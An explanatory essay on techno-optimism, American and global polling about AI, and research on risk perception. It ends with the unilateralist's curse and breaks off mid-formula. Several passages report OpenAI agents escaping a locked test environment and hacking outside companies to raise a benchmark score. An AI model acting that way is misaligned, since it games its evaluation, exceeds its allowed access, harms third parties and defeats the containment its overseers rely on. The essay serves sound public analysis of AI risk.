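# Technological optimism, concern about risk, and the case for deploying powerful AI quickly under competition

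## Who is optimistic about AI, who is worried, and what each group does

Technological optimism is the belief that a technology's benefits will exceed its harms, or that people will solve the harms in time. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) traces arguments about it back at least to the Industrial Revolution. Artificial intelligence (AI) has intensified these arguments. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models and are known as frontier developers. Some of their researchers expect this work to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of those researchers also think the work carries a catastrophic risk, a chance of mass death or of a permanent loss of human control, but the companies are continuing it.

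Some of the people building AI are optimists who discount the danger, but this explains the builders as a group less well than one might expect, partly because "optimist" covers several different beliefs.

### What counts as optimism

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), defines optimism as a lasting commitment to the view that good does or will prevail over bad. A techno-optimist adds that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. The strongest version holds that good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this, while the weakest holds that good may prevail by a little and that technology helps. Anyone defending a version must establish what the facts are or will be, which values to judge them by, that the facts are good by those values, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Danaher thinks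 the strong version is indefensible because it requires knowledge of the future that nobody has. He defends a modest version that rests on what people choose to do, and he thinks optimism about machines is most credible when it depends on good institutions for selecting and checking them.

Königs (2022), in *What is Techno-Optimism?*, thinks Danaher has set the wrong test. Someone who firmly believes that AI will make the world much better is surely an optimist about AI, whether or not she has any view on the world's overall balance of good and bad. And people argue about optimism because they want to know whether to unleash a technology, restrain it or stop it. For that they need to know whether it will make things better or worse than they are. (Danaher had anticipated this. In a bad enough world, he replies, an extra ice cream a week would be an improvement and no ground for optimism.)

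Königs's own definition of optimism accounts for risk. An optimist thinks that a technology's possible outcomes, given how good or bad and how likely each one is, make its arrival preferable to the status quo. He gives the example of a technology with a roughly 80% chance of a net benefit and a 20% chance of human extinction. Königs classes someone who believes those numbers as a pessimist, even though she thinks the good outcome is much more likely. If one simply weighed outcomes by their probability, the technology would be worth the risk only if the benefit were more than a quarter as good as extinction is bad. Königs does not commit himself to that rule, and he does not say how small the risk of extinction would have to be for superintelligent AI to be welcome.

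Business schools use the word more narrowly. MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?* defines it as the belief that new technology will "automatically" make society, and workers in particular, better off. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reject that belief, pointing out that British workers gained from industrialisation only after the country had rebuilt its institutions. Few people defend the automatic version outright, though the investor Marc Andreessen comes close in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Watson and colleagues quote him as saying that more technology can solve any material problem. The usual position is milder. *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press textbook, describes optimists who grant that some technologies have done harm but expect new "techno-fixes" for many of today's problems.

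### Belief, conduct and justification

People who talk about AI optimism often run together three claims:

- People believe the benefits will win.
- Action runs ahead of safeguards, whatever people believe.
- Going fast is right.

Surveys can test the claim about what people believe, but testing the claim about what they do requires evidence such as release dates, incidents and money. Surveys and release dates can't settle whether deploying AI quickly is right, which depends on the size of the risk, what would be lost by waiting and what rivals would do.

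In practice, too, how optimistic or fearful people are about AI does not by itself predict what they do. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in the summer of 2026 that "We can't pause", because China would not, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His argument does not depend on optimism, since someone who expected AI to be a disaster could accept it if they thought a Chinese lead would be worse. In the same week, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he was leaving rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI towards systems that people may be unable to control, while colleagues who shared his fears stayed.

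### Training, internal deployment and release

"Going fast" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to any of at least three things a developer does with a model. The developer trains the model, using large clusters of computers to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. It deploys the trained model inside the company to write code, run experiments and take part in tests. It also releases the model to customers or the public.

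The dangers differ at each step, and withholding a model from the public removes only some of them. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in pursuit of a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports all of these disclosures. The public uses Claude too, but the code-writing and the security test were both internal uses. A company can also slow one step while speeding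 up another. After the escape, OpenAI paused some of its training, but soon afterwards it released another model, GPT-6 Astra, and within days it revealed that a stronger, unreleased one had proved a famous open problem in mathematics.

### From the pause letter to autumn 2026

The argument over pace became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful models. More than 33,000 people signed it, but training continued. That October, Andreessen published his manifesto and President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. The European Union gave final approval to its AI Act in June 2024. In 2026, warnings came from inside the companies. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, and on 4 June it called for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI development. On 21 July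 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international limits on the pace of AI development. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Public optimism does not seem to be driving all this, because it does not show in opinion polls in the United States, where most of the frontier developers are based.

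The best single collection of surveys is Roser's (2026) *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, which includes only surveys that chose their respondents at random, five in all. Random sampling can affect the results substantially. One poll that anyone could sign up to take found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, it found 3%. The AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI, reported in Labow's (2026) *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* and Ortutay and Sanders's (2026) *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also used a random panel.

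| Pollster and dates (2026) | US adults | What it asked | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more good or more harm? | 55% harm, 34% good | Roser |
| Gallup and Bentley University, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Overall view of AI, with a middle answer on offer | 9% positive | Roser |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or both equally? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in the middle | Roser |
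| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right | Labow; Ortutay and Sanders |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI a good or a bad thing for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" | Roser |

The share of people who are optimistic ranges from 9% when a poll offers a middle answer to 34% when it doesn't, but it is never a majority. Optimism has also declined. In 2021 Pew found about two concerned Americans for every excited one, and by 2026 it found more than five, though the earlier question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, with the sharpest decline among young adults.

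The most dramatic figure, from a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, deserves the most caution. Asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser reads the total, 73%, as the share who believe that the risk exists. That reading is fair up to a point, but Quinnipiac named the danger and asked only how worried people were, and it is easy to say you are "somewhat concerned" about almost anything. We therefore learn little from the answers about how likely people think extinction is, or what they would give up to avoid it.

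Answers about the pace of AI are steadier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% held this view in February 2026, while only 2% thought progress was too slow. AP-NORC found 64% seven months later, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, the reason President Trump has given for not slowing down. None of these questions separates training from release, so someone who would ban the training of stronger models can give the same answer as someone who only dislikes chatbots in schools.

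In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. The institute campaigns for these policies, so its results should count for less than AP-NORC's, but the two are consistent. Most respondents also expected somebody to build superhuman AI regardless.

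### People use what they distrust

Meanwhile, Americans are using AI more. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the week before their May 2026 survey, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same survey, 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports in its subtitle that AI use is increasing while views of it are becoming more negative.

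A person can reasonably find a chatbot useful and still think the technology is bad for the country. A developer therefore cannot cite its user numbers as evidence that people want AI deployed quickly.

The same people can also be both hopeful and afraid. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Almost half (48%) put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% feared that it would take jobs. Berkowitz found a similar split over the economy in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026). In an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, people expected AI to bring growth but not jobs. Overall sentiment scored 42 out of 100.

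### Experts and developers' staff expect more

People who work on AI think better of it than the public does. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Pew Research Center in April 2025, compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts. In those surveys, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 47% of the experts and 11% of the public said they were more excited than concerned about AI. But the experts were about as likely as the public to worry that the government would regulate AI too little.

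*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, suggests how those two answers fit together. It predates today's agents. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still put at least a 5% chance on something as bad as human extinction. It is unclear how many of them would count as optimists under Königs's definition.

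The widest gap in recent data is over how powerful AI will become, rather than how beneficial it will be. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the public and staff at Anthropic, their own company, mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, surveyed in August 2026. It also reports that when the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, median US growth in 2030 came out at 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff.

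The 91% is not a measure of optimism, because a machine that can win a Nobel prize may also be able to do a great deal of damage. People who worry about superintelligence worry because they expect it to work. Sacher and colleagues found that, among both staff and the public, those who expected AI to take over more of their own job also expected more unemployment. The two groups differ mainly in how much AI they expect.

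### Outside the United States

Two surveys of 37 countries, one by Gallup and one by Pew, appeared within a week of each other in September 2026, and their headlines conflict. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that optimism outweighs concern, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings led in 34 of the 37 countries. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026) described a mixture of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and inequality. Pew found more concern than excitement in most of its countries, according to a Russian-language summary, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026).

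Gallup and Pew surveyed different countries and asked different questions. Gallup compared positive feelings with negative ones, while Pew asked about AI's spread through daily life. The American results show how much such differences can change the answers, so neither survey's headline figure alone shows what the world thinks. Both surveys found the most worry in rich and Western countries. In Pew's data, 53% of people in Australia and 52% in the United States were concerned, while in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel and South Korea more people were excited than concerned. Yet 76% of South Koreans also expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

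### Where optimism does lead

Optimism about AI is easier to find in spending than in polls. Axios reports that building AI data centres is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is tied to those shares. Investors on that scale must expect AI to succeed commercially, but not necessarily to be good for everyone. A share price reflects what shareholders hope to earn. Harm to other people, which economists call an external cost, affects that price only if somebody makes the company pay for it.

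Watson and colleagues observe that journalists, campaign groups and academics do most to spread scepticism about AI, while investors, entrepreneurs and politicians who favour light regulation often promote optimism. The sceptics publish and petition, but the optimists hold the capital and much of the authority over what companies train and when they release it, so they influence the pace of AI far more than their numbers would suggest.

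### Builders who are hopeful and alarmed

But by 2026, that division had broken down inside the companies. Days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's number is lower than the 20% in Königs's example, but the belief is similar.

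Axios reported that some of the OpenAI researchers who signed the pacing petition went further. Leo Gao compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever more capable AI, to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

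Some people who warn about AI continue to build it, which raises the question of how seriously to take their warnings. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told readers not to confuse a technology company's messages with its lobbying, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits. That is a good reason to discount corporate statements, but a weaker reason to discount warnings from individuals such as Coxon, who gave up his job. Users, who have nothing to lobby for, also express both hope and alarm. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's interview study of Claude users in 159 countries, found that these mostly appeared as tensions within one person rather than as rival camps.

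Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a leading advocate of faster AI who also worries about its risks. He called the July escape the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios. He also told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. The signatories of the pacing petition say they carry on in the meantime because, under "intense competitive pressure", no laboratory can ease off alone. The July escape suggests that keeping the strongest models for internal use would not be enough, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face started from OpenAI's own locked test environment.

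## How people judge a risk when they want the benefit

Many Americans use chatbots they distrust, and some engineers build systems that frighten them. People made similar trade-offs with cars, power stations and pesticides long before AI, and since the 1960s researchers have tried to work out how people decide which risks to accept.

### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, tried to measure how much risk of accidental death people would accept in exchange for a technology's benefits. He inferred this from accident records and economic data instead of asking people, because he assumed that a society reaches an acceptable balance through trial, error and correction. Researchers call this method revealed preference. For each activity, he estimated the risk in deaths per hour of exposure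 and the benefit in dollars per person, then looked for a pattern.

Chauncey Starr reported that the risk people accept seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, R ∝ B³, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also reported that people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from hazards they have no say in. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, illustrate the contrast with skiing and food preservatives.

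Starr hedged his figures and called the cube relation crude, but other writers began to cite them almost as laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen (1975) therefore reanalysed his data using his method in *Revealed Preferences*, and found that the data did not support either figure.

The cube relation came partly from miners' wages, since accident rates rose with about the third power of pay. But an employer has to pay a miner something even in a perfectly safe mine. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for the basic work, the curve became almost a straight line. The best fit for the voluntary activities in Starr's data was a power of 1.8. Starr had only four points for involuntary activities, and he had placed one, natural hazards, arbitrarily because they have no benefit to measure. The other three gave a power of about six. On these fits, doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted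 risk by about 3.5 for a voluntary activity and by 64 for an involuntary one, which is hard to believe.

The thousandfold gap doesn't hold either. The two curves have different exponents, so the distance between them changes, and they cross. Each doubling of the benefit would shrink the gap by a factor of about eighteen. Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control matters to people, but they thought any fixed ratio was speculative. They didn't trust their own exponents much either, since moving a single point would change them, and a point's position depends heavily on how the benefit is estimated. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would vanish without it. Otway and Cohen got only about $100 from the utilities' contribution to national output, even when they counted gas and sanitary services as electricity.

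The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had made a more basic objection in a 1970 *Washington Post* column. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station, treated that toll as a trade-off society had accepted, and used it as a standard for judging nuclear power. Lederberg pointed out that someone worried about electrocution can pay for safer wiring, but he wasn't sure where he could emigrate to avoid reactors. Living with a risk doesn't show that people accept it if they have no way to refuse it. Lederberg wrote that risk analysts should be looking for trouble, and that "we dare not confide our futures to irrepressible or even tempered optimists".

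### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands a list of thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants judged how much each one benefits society, and others judged the risk of dying from it. Everyone then stated whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to become. Finally, they rated each item on nine scales, such as how new the risk is, how much a person can control it, and whether people think about it calmly or with dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe this design in *What makes risk acceptable* and repeat it with 75 Americans they recruited online in 2013.

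The 1978 participants thought that half of the risks were too high. This counts against Starr's view that society had already found an acceptable balance, since people should not want to change half of it if it had. Slovic and colleagues reported similar results from later surveys, but also found some support for Starr, because people do tolerate higher risks from activities they consider very beneficial. Whether people choose the risk was only one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe. Even the link with benefit was modest in 1978 (correlations of 0.42 and 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match), and Fox-Glassman and Weber did not find it.

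The nine scales overlap a good deal and reduce statistically to two dimensions. One is dread, which combines catastrophe, fatal consequences and gut fear. The other is how unknown the risk is, meaning new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. Dread does drive concern, but the evidence for the common claim that unfamiliarity also drives it is weak. In 1978 perceived risk rose with dread and with the likelihood that an accident would kill, but it had almost no correlation with newness (0.05). In 2013 the better-known risks scored higher, which makes sense given that handguns, smoking and fire fighting were near the top of the list. Newer technologies did look riskier when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, but with nine overlapping scales and thirty items, any one of those estimates is shaky.

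Some disagreements about risk are about what the word should cover, and don't come from public ignorance. Slovic and colleagues report that when laypeople estimate annual deaths, their answers look somewhat like the technical figures. When asked about "risk", however, they also consider things that a yearly death toll leaves out, such as a threat to future generations. Experts' judgments of risk stay closer to the death toll.

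### Liking a technology makes it look safer

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judge a technology or activity high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. The link depended on their overall evaluation of it, and people who liked it thought it was both useful and safe.

In the real world, risk and benefit probably rise together, because a dangerous activity that does little good is likely to get banned, so the dangerous activities that remain should tend to be useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) make this point in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They propose that people judge both risk and benefit from a single good or bad feeling instead of weighing the two separately, a short cut they call the affect heuristic. But the inverse link found in 1994 between people's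 ratings of risk and benefit had another possible explanation. People might carefully subtract an activity's benefits from its risk and report what is left, which would produce the same link without involving feelings.

Finucane and colleagues tested the two explanations by putting some people under time pressure. Careful subtraction takes longer than going by feeling, so a deadline should weaken the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit if people subtract, and strengthen it if they go by feeling. Fifty-four first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 technologies and activities on seven-point scales, first for risk and then for benefit, or in the reverse order. Half of them had no time limit. The others saw a countdown clock and had 5.2 seconds per item before the computer started beeping.

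For each technology, the researchers then calculated the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the students. A value near −1 means the students who thought the technology most beneficial also thought it safest, while zero means no link.

| Item | With the clock | Without the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Chemical plants | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Cars | −0.48 | −0.36 |
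| Mobile phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Nuclear power plants | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Average of all 23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The link was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. Analysing the same ratings within each student, across the technologies, gave a smaller difference (−0.45 against −0.33) of borderline statistical significance. The sample was also a small group of teenagers. In the right-hand column, students who could take their time showed only a faint tendency to see the technologies they valued as safe.

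The second experiment bears most directly on wanting a benefit. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short paragraph about each technology and rated everything again. Depending on the group, the paragraphs argued that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. No student read about both risks and benefits. Someone who reads only about benefits learns nothing about risk, so on a strictly analytical view their risk rating should stay the same.

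Paragraphs that praised the benefits lowered students' ratings of the risk for all three technologies. The effect also worked in the other direction. After students read that nuclear power has a good safety record, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph hadn't mentioned any benefits.

The averages combine very different responses. Only half of the paragraphs changed the rating they were meant to change. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. The experiment also can't fully rule out that readers were making sensible inferences. The paragraph on nuclear benefits mentioned that reactors already supply a substantial share of American electricity, and a reader might reasonably conclude that regulators would not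 have allowed this if reactors were very dangerous. Still, if the result carries over to AI, a developer that talks only about cures for disease will make its models look somewhat safer to some of its audience without offering any evidence about safety.

### Perhaps people have simply learned

A defender of technology could reasonably reply that people once feared many inventions that turned out well. Someone who expects the dangers of a promising new invention to be manageable may therefore be generalising from experience rather than showing bias.

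Fox-Glassman and Weber's comparison partly supports this reply. Participants judged 40% of the risks to be about right in 1978 and 66% in 2013, while the share they wanted reduced fell from 50% to 26%. Many of the dangers had also shrunk. The American smoking rate fell from 34% to 19%, and deaths from firearms fell from a peak of 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. Flying became much safer, and people dreaded commercial aviation less. Fox-Glassman and Weber think falling risks are the likelier reason for the change in attitude, though they cannot prove it. The League members surveyed in 1978 were also an environmentally minded group who may have set a stricter standard than the later online sample.

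Learning from experience doesn't explain attitudes to vaccines. They became safer and more effective over the same decades, yet people in 2013 rated them higher on both dread and the unknown than people had in 1978. Experience also can't explain the effect of time pressure in Finucane and colleagues' first experiment, since students with five seconds to answer had lived through the same history as those with plenty of time. Both explanations can be true, with learning changing attitudes over decades and how much someone likes a technology affecting the judgement they make on the spot.

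But the learning argument, like Starr's method, relies on people making mistakes, noticing them and correcting them. Aeroplane crashes are terrible, but investigators can study each one and the airlines survive to fix the fault. *Risk and Reason* (2002), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes computer experiments in which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people try to solve social problems. Those who succeeded seemed either to take small, reversible steps or to see the full set of effects at once. If a technology caused a permanent loss of human control, people could not correct the mistake, so a long run of successes with recoverable technologies is weak evidence about technologies that carry this risk. Selection also skews the record, because the technologies that people remember as having paid off are mostly the ones they kept.

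### The same feelings can exaggerate danger

If liking something makes it seem safer, dreading it should make it seem both more dangerous and less useful. Finucane and colleagues found this when they gave students a paragraph about radioactive waste and Chernobyl. Reading it lowered the students' opinion of nuclear power's benefits.

Nuclear power scored higher on dread than anything else on Fox-Glassman and Weber's list. Their participants gave it a risk score of 64, compared with 56 for smoking and 50 for motor vehicles, although cars kill and injure many more people each year. Sunstein describes a similar reaction to a train crash that killed several people at Hatfield in England in 2000. A third of Britain's rail passengers then switched to the roads, which were more dangerous. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, asks whether governments make the same mistake by responding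 strongly to rare and vivid dangers such as nuclear accidents and putting too little effort into cars, diet and smoking.

People who call nuclear power very risky don't necessarily want its safety improved the most. The participants who had rated risks in 2013 wanted cars to become nearly eight times safer and nuclear power only two and a half times safer. A strong reaction to a small accident can also be reasonable. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in the United States killed nobody immediately, and scientists expected few if any later cancers, but it damaged the whole nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that an accident matters partly for what it reveals about future trouble. An accident in a poorly understood system can be a warning about similar systems, even if nobody dies.

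The affect heuristic can lead people to favour a technology or to oppose it. Someone who thinks of AI as a patient tutor and someone who thinks of it as a runaway weapon can both rely on the heuristic and reach opposite conclusions, each with more confidence than the evidence allows.

### Optimism about oneself and one's own plans

Some biases lean towards optimism. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as getting a well-paid job, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as serious illness. They can't all have been right, although many could have been right about rare misfortunes, because a few people at high risk pull the average up and leave most people below it. The more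 the students thought a person could control a bad event, the more optimistic they were about avoiding it. Weinstein then had a second group read what other students had listed as affecting their own chances, and this group's optimism fell but did not disappear. One cause seems to be that people know what they are doing to avoid trouble and forget that others are doing the same.

In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a related error in how people forecast their own projects. Planners usually take what the two call the inside view. They think about the project at hand, imagine the steps to completion and add some time for the obstacles they can foresee. Someone who takes the outside view ignores most of these details and asks how similar projects turned out.

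Their best example comes from Kahneman's own experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had all taken at least seven years, yet the expert's own estimate had just fallen within the team's range. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

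The expert had the relevant facts but had not thought to use them, which is why more information does not always correct the inside view. A team that can picture every step of its plan for keeping a powerful model under control could make the same mistake, and would find it harder to correct because nobody has a record of similar projects to consult. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people also tend to be too timid when they consider each gamble by itself, and that managers' optimistic forecasts partly offset this, so the result is not always recklessness.

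### Perceived risks and benefits of AI

*LLMs for health* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, suggests that people's views of AI are less unified than a pure affect heuristic would imply. It measured perceived benefits and perceived risks separately. People who had heard of AI chatbots but never used them rated the benefits 0.42 points lower than users did, and people who had never heard of them rated the benefits 0.37 points lower. People with more trust in institutions also tended to perceive greater benefits (a coefficient of 0.14).

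Different factors predicted perceived risk. More educated participants rated the risks 0.37 points higher than less educated ones, and people on the political left saw more risk than people on the right (a coefficient of 0.36). If one feeling drove both judgements, whatever raised the benefit score should have lowered the risk score. But the factors that influenced the two scores hardly overlapped. This is only indirect evidence against a single feeling, since the direct test is whether each person's two ratings move together. The gap between users and non-users is also ambiguous. Using a chatbot may teach people what it is good for, or people who already expected to benefit may be the ones who try it.

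Other studies measure the two judgements together. *From tools to thieves* (2025) built a single index of trust from people's agreement that AI will be accurate, that it will be safe and that it will have a positive effect on most people. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans whether the benefits of developing AI further outweigh the risks or the reverse. Both are reasonable ways to get an overall verdict, but someone who thinks AI is very useful and very dangerous may get the same middling score as someone who thinks it is neither, and the two might want very different policies. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) gets closer to what people would do by asking them to rate the risk of ten specific AI applications and, separately, how willing they would be to adopt each one.

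In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who supported slowing AI development also tended to support stronger regulation, with a correlation of 0.64. Either a general dislike of AI or a considered belief that the technology is dangerous would produce that pattern.

The medical chatbot study concerns released products, which people can try and stop using if they don't like them. Training a stronger model, or deploying one inside a company, exposes people who haven't chosen to use it. For example, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026. Lederberg's complaint about reactors largely applies here, because a person who is comfortable with a chatbot has accepted the risk of using that chatbot and may never have heard of the stronger model in the laboratory.

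## Why builders and investors lean towards optimism

Hoping for a benefit can bias anyone's view of a risk, but only a small number of founders, executives and investors decide when to train or release a frontier model. They may lean towards optimism because of how people come to hold those jobs, what they have promised, who bears the harm when things go wrong, and what they have got used to. There is good evidence for these processes in some other settings, such as small businesses and the space shuttle. For AI companies, the evidence is mostly indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite.

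### Optimists start companies

For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly of shops and service firms. The typical owner had been in business for a year and worked at least 60 hours a week. 81% put their business's chances of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% put them at 10 in 10. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

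A business that changes hands hasn't necessarily failed, so the gap between these figures doesn't prove that the owners were wrong. Two other results are stronger evidence that they were too optimistic. On average, owners rated their own business's chances of success at 8.1 in 10 but those of "any business like yours" at only 5.9, and 68% rated their own chances above those of similar businesses while 5% rated them below. Their optimism was also almost unrelated to how well prepared they were. Nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds they gave.

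The survey doesn't show that optimism made these people start businesses, because they answered after they had committed their money. Cooper and colleagues point out that people tend to talk up an option once they have chosen it.

In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo reported an experiment in which players chose whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, each entrant beyond the market's capacity lost $10, and anyone who stayed out neither won nor lost. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on skill at puzzles or trivia. More players entered when skill counted, and so they earned less. The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seemed to forget that the other players had volunteered for the same reason, an error that Camerer and Lovallo called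 reference group neglect.

People don't crowd into every market, though. *Overconfidence*, a chapter in Jason Collins's online guide to behavioural economics, describes a 2007 experiment by Don Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered when an industry looked easy and too few when it looked difficult. Training a frontier model looks very difficult, so this kind of overconfidence may explain the many companies that build products on released models better than the few that train their own. Some entrants may not be overconfident at all, because people often prefer to bet on a subject they know well, even when they think the odds are no better than in a game of chance.

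Selection can continue after a company is founded. When someone like Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic because he fears where the work is heading, the remaining staff are slightly more comfortable with the work on average, and future managers come from among them. But this selection is far from complete, since the people who signed the pacing petition were still working at AI companies.

### The most optimistic actor decides

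Builders could launch too much even if, as a group, they are no more optimistic than anyone else. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who can each take a step that affects everybody. All want what is best for everyone, and each makes an independent, imperfect estimate of the step's value. The step happens if any one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the highest estimate determines the outcome. The highest of many estimates is usually too high, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

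Suppose that launching a certain model is truly worth −1, where zero means no net effect. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly launches if its error is greater than 1. The probability of that is p = 1 − F(1) ≈ 0.16, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. All N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one launches is

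P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

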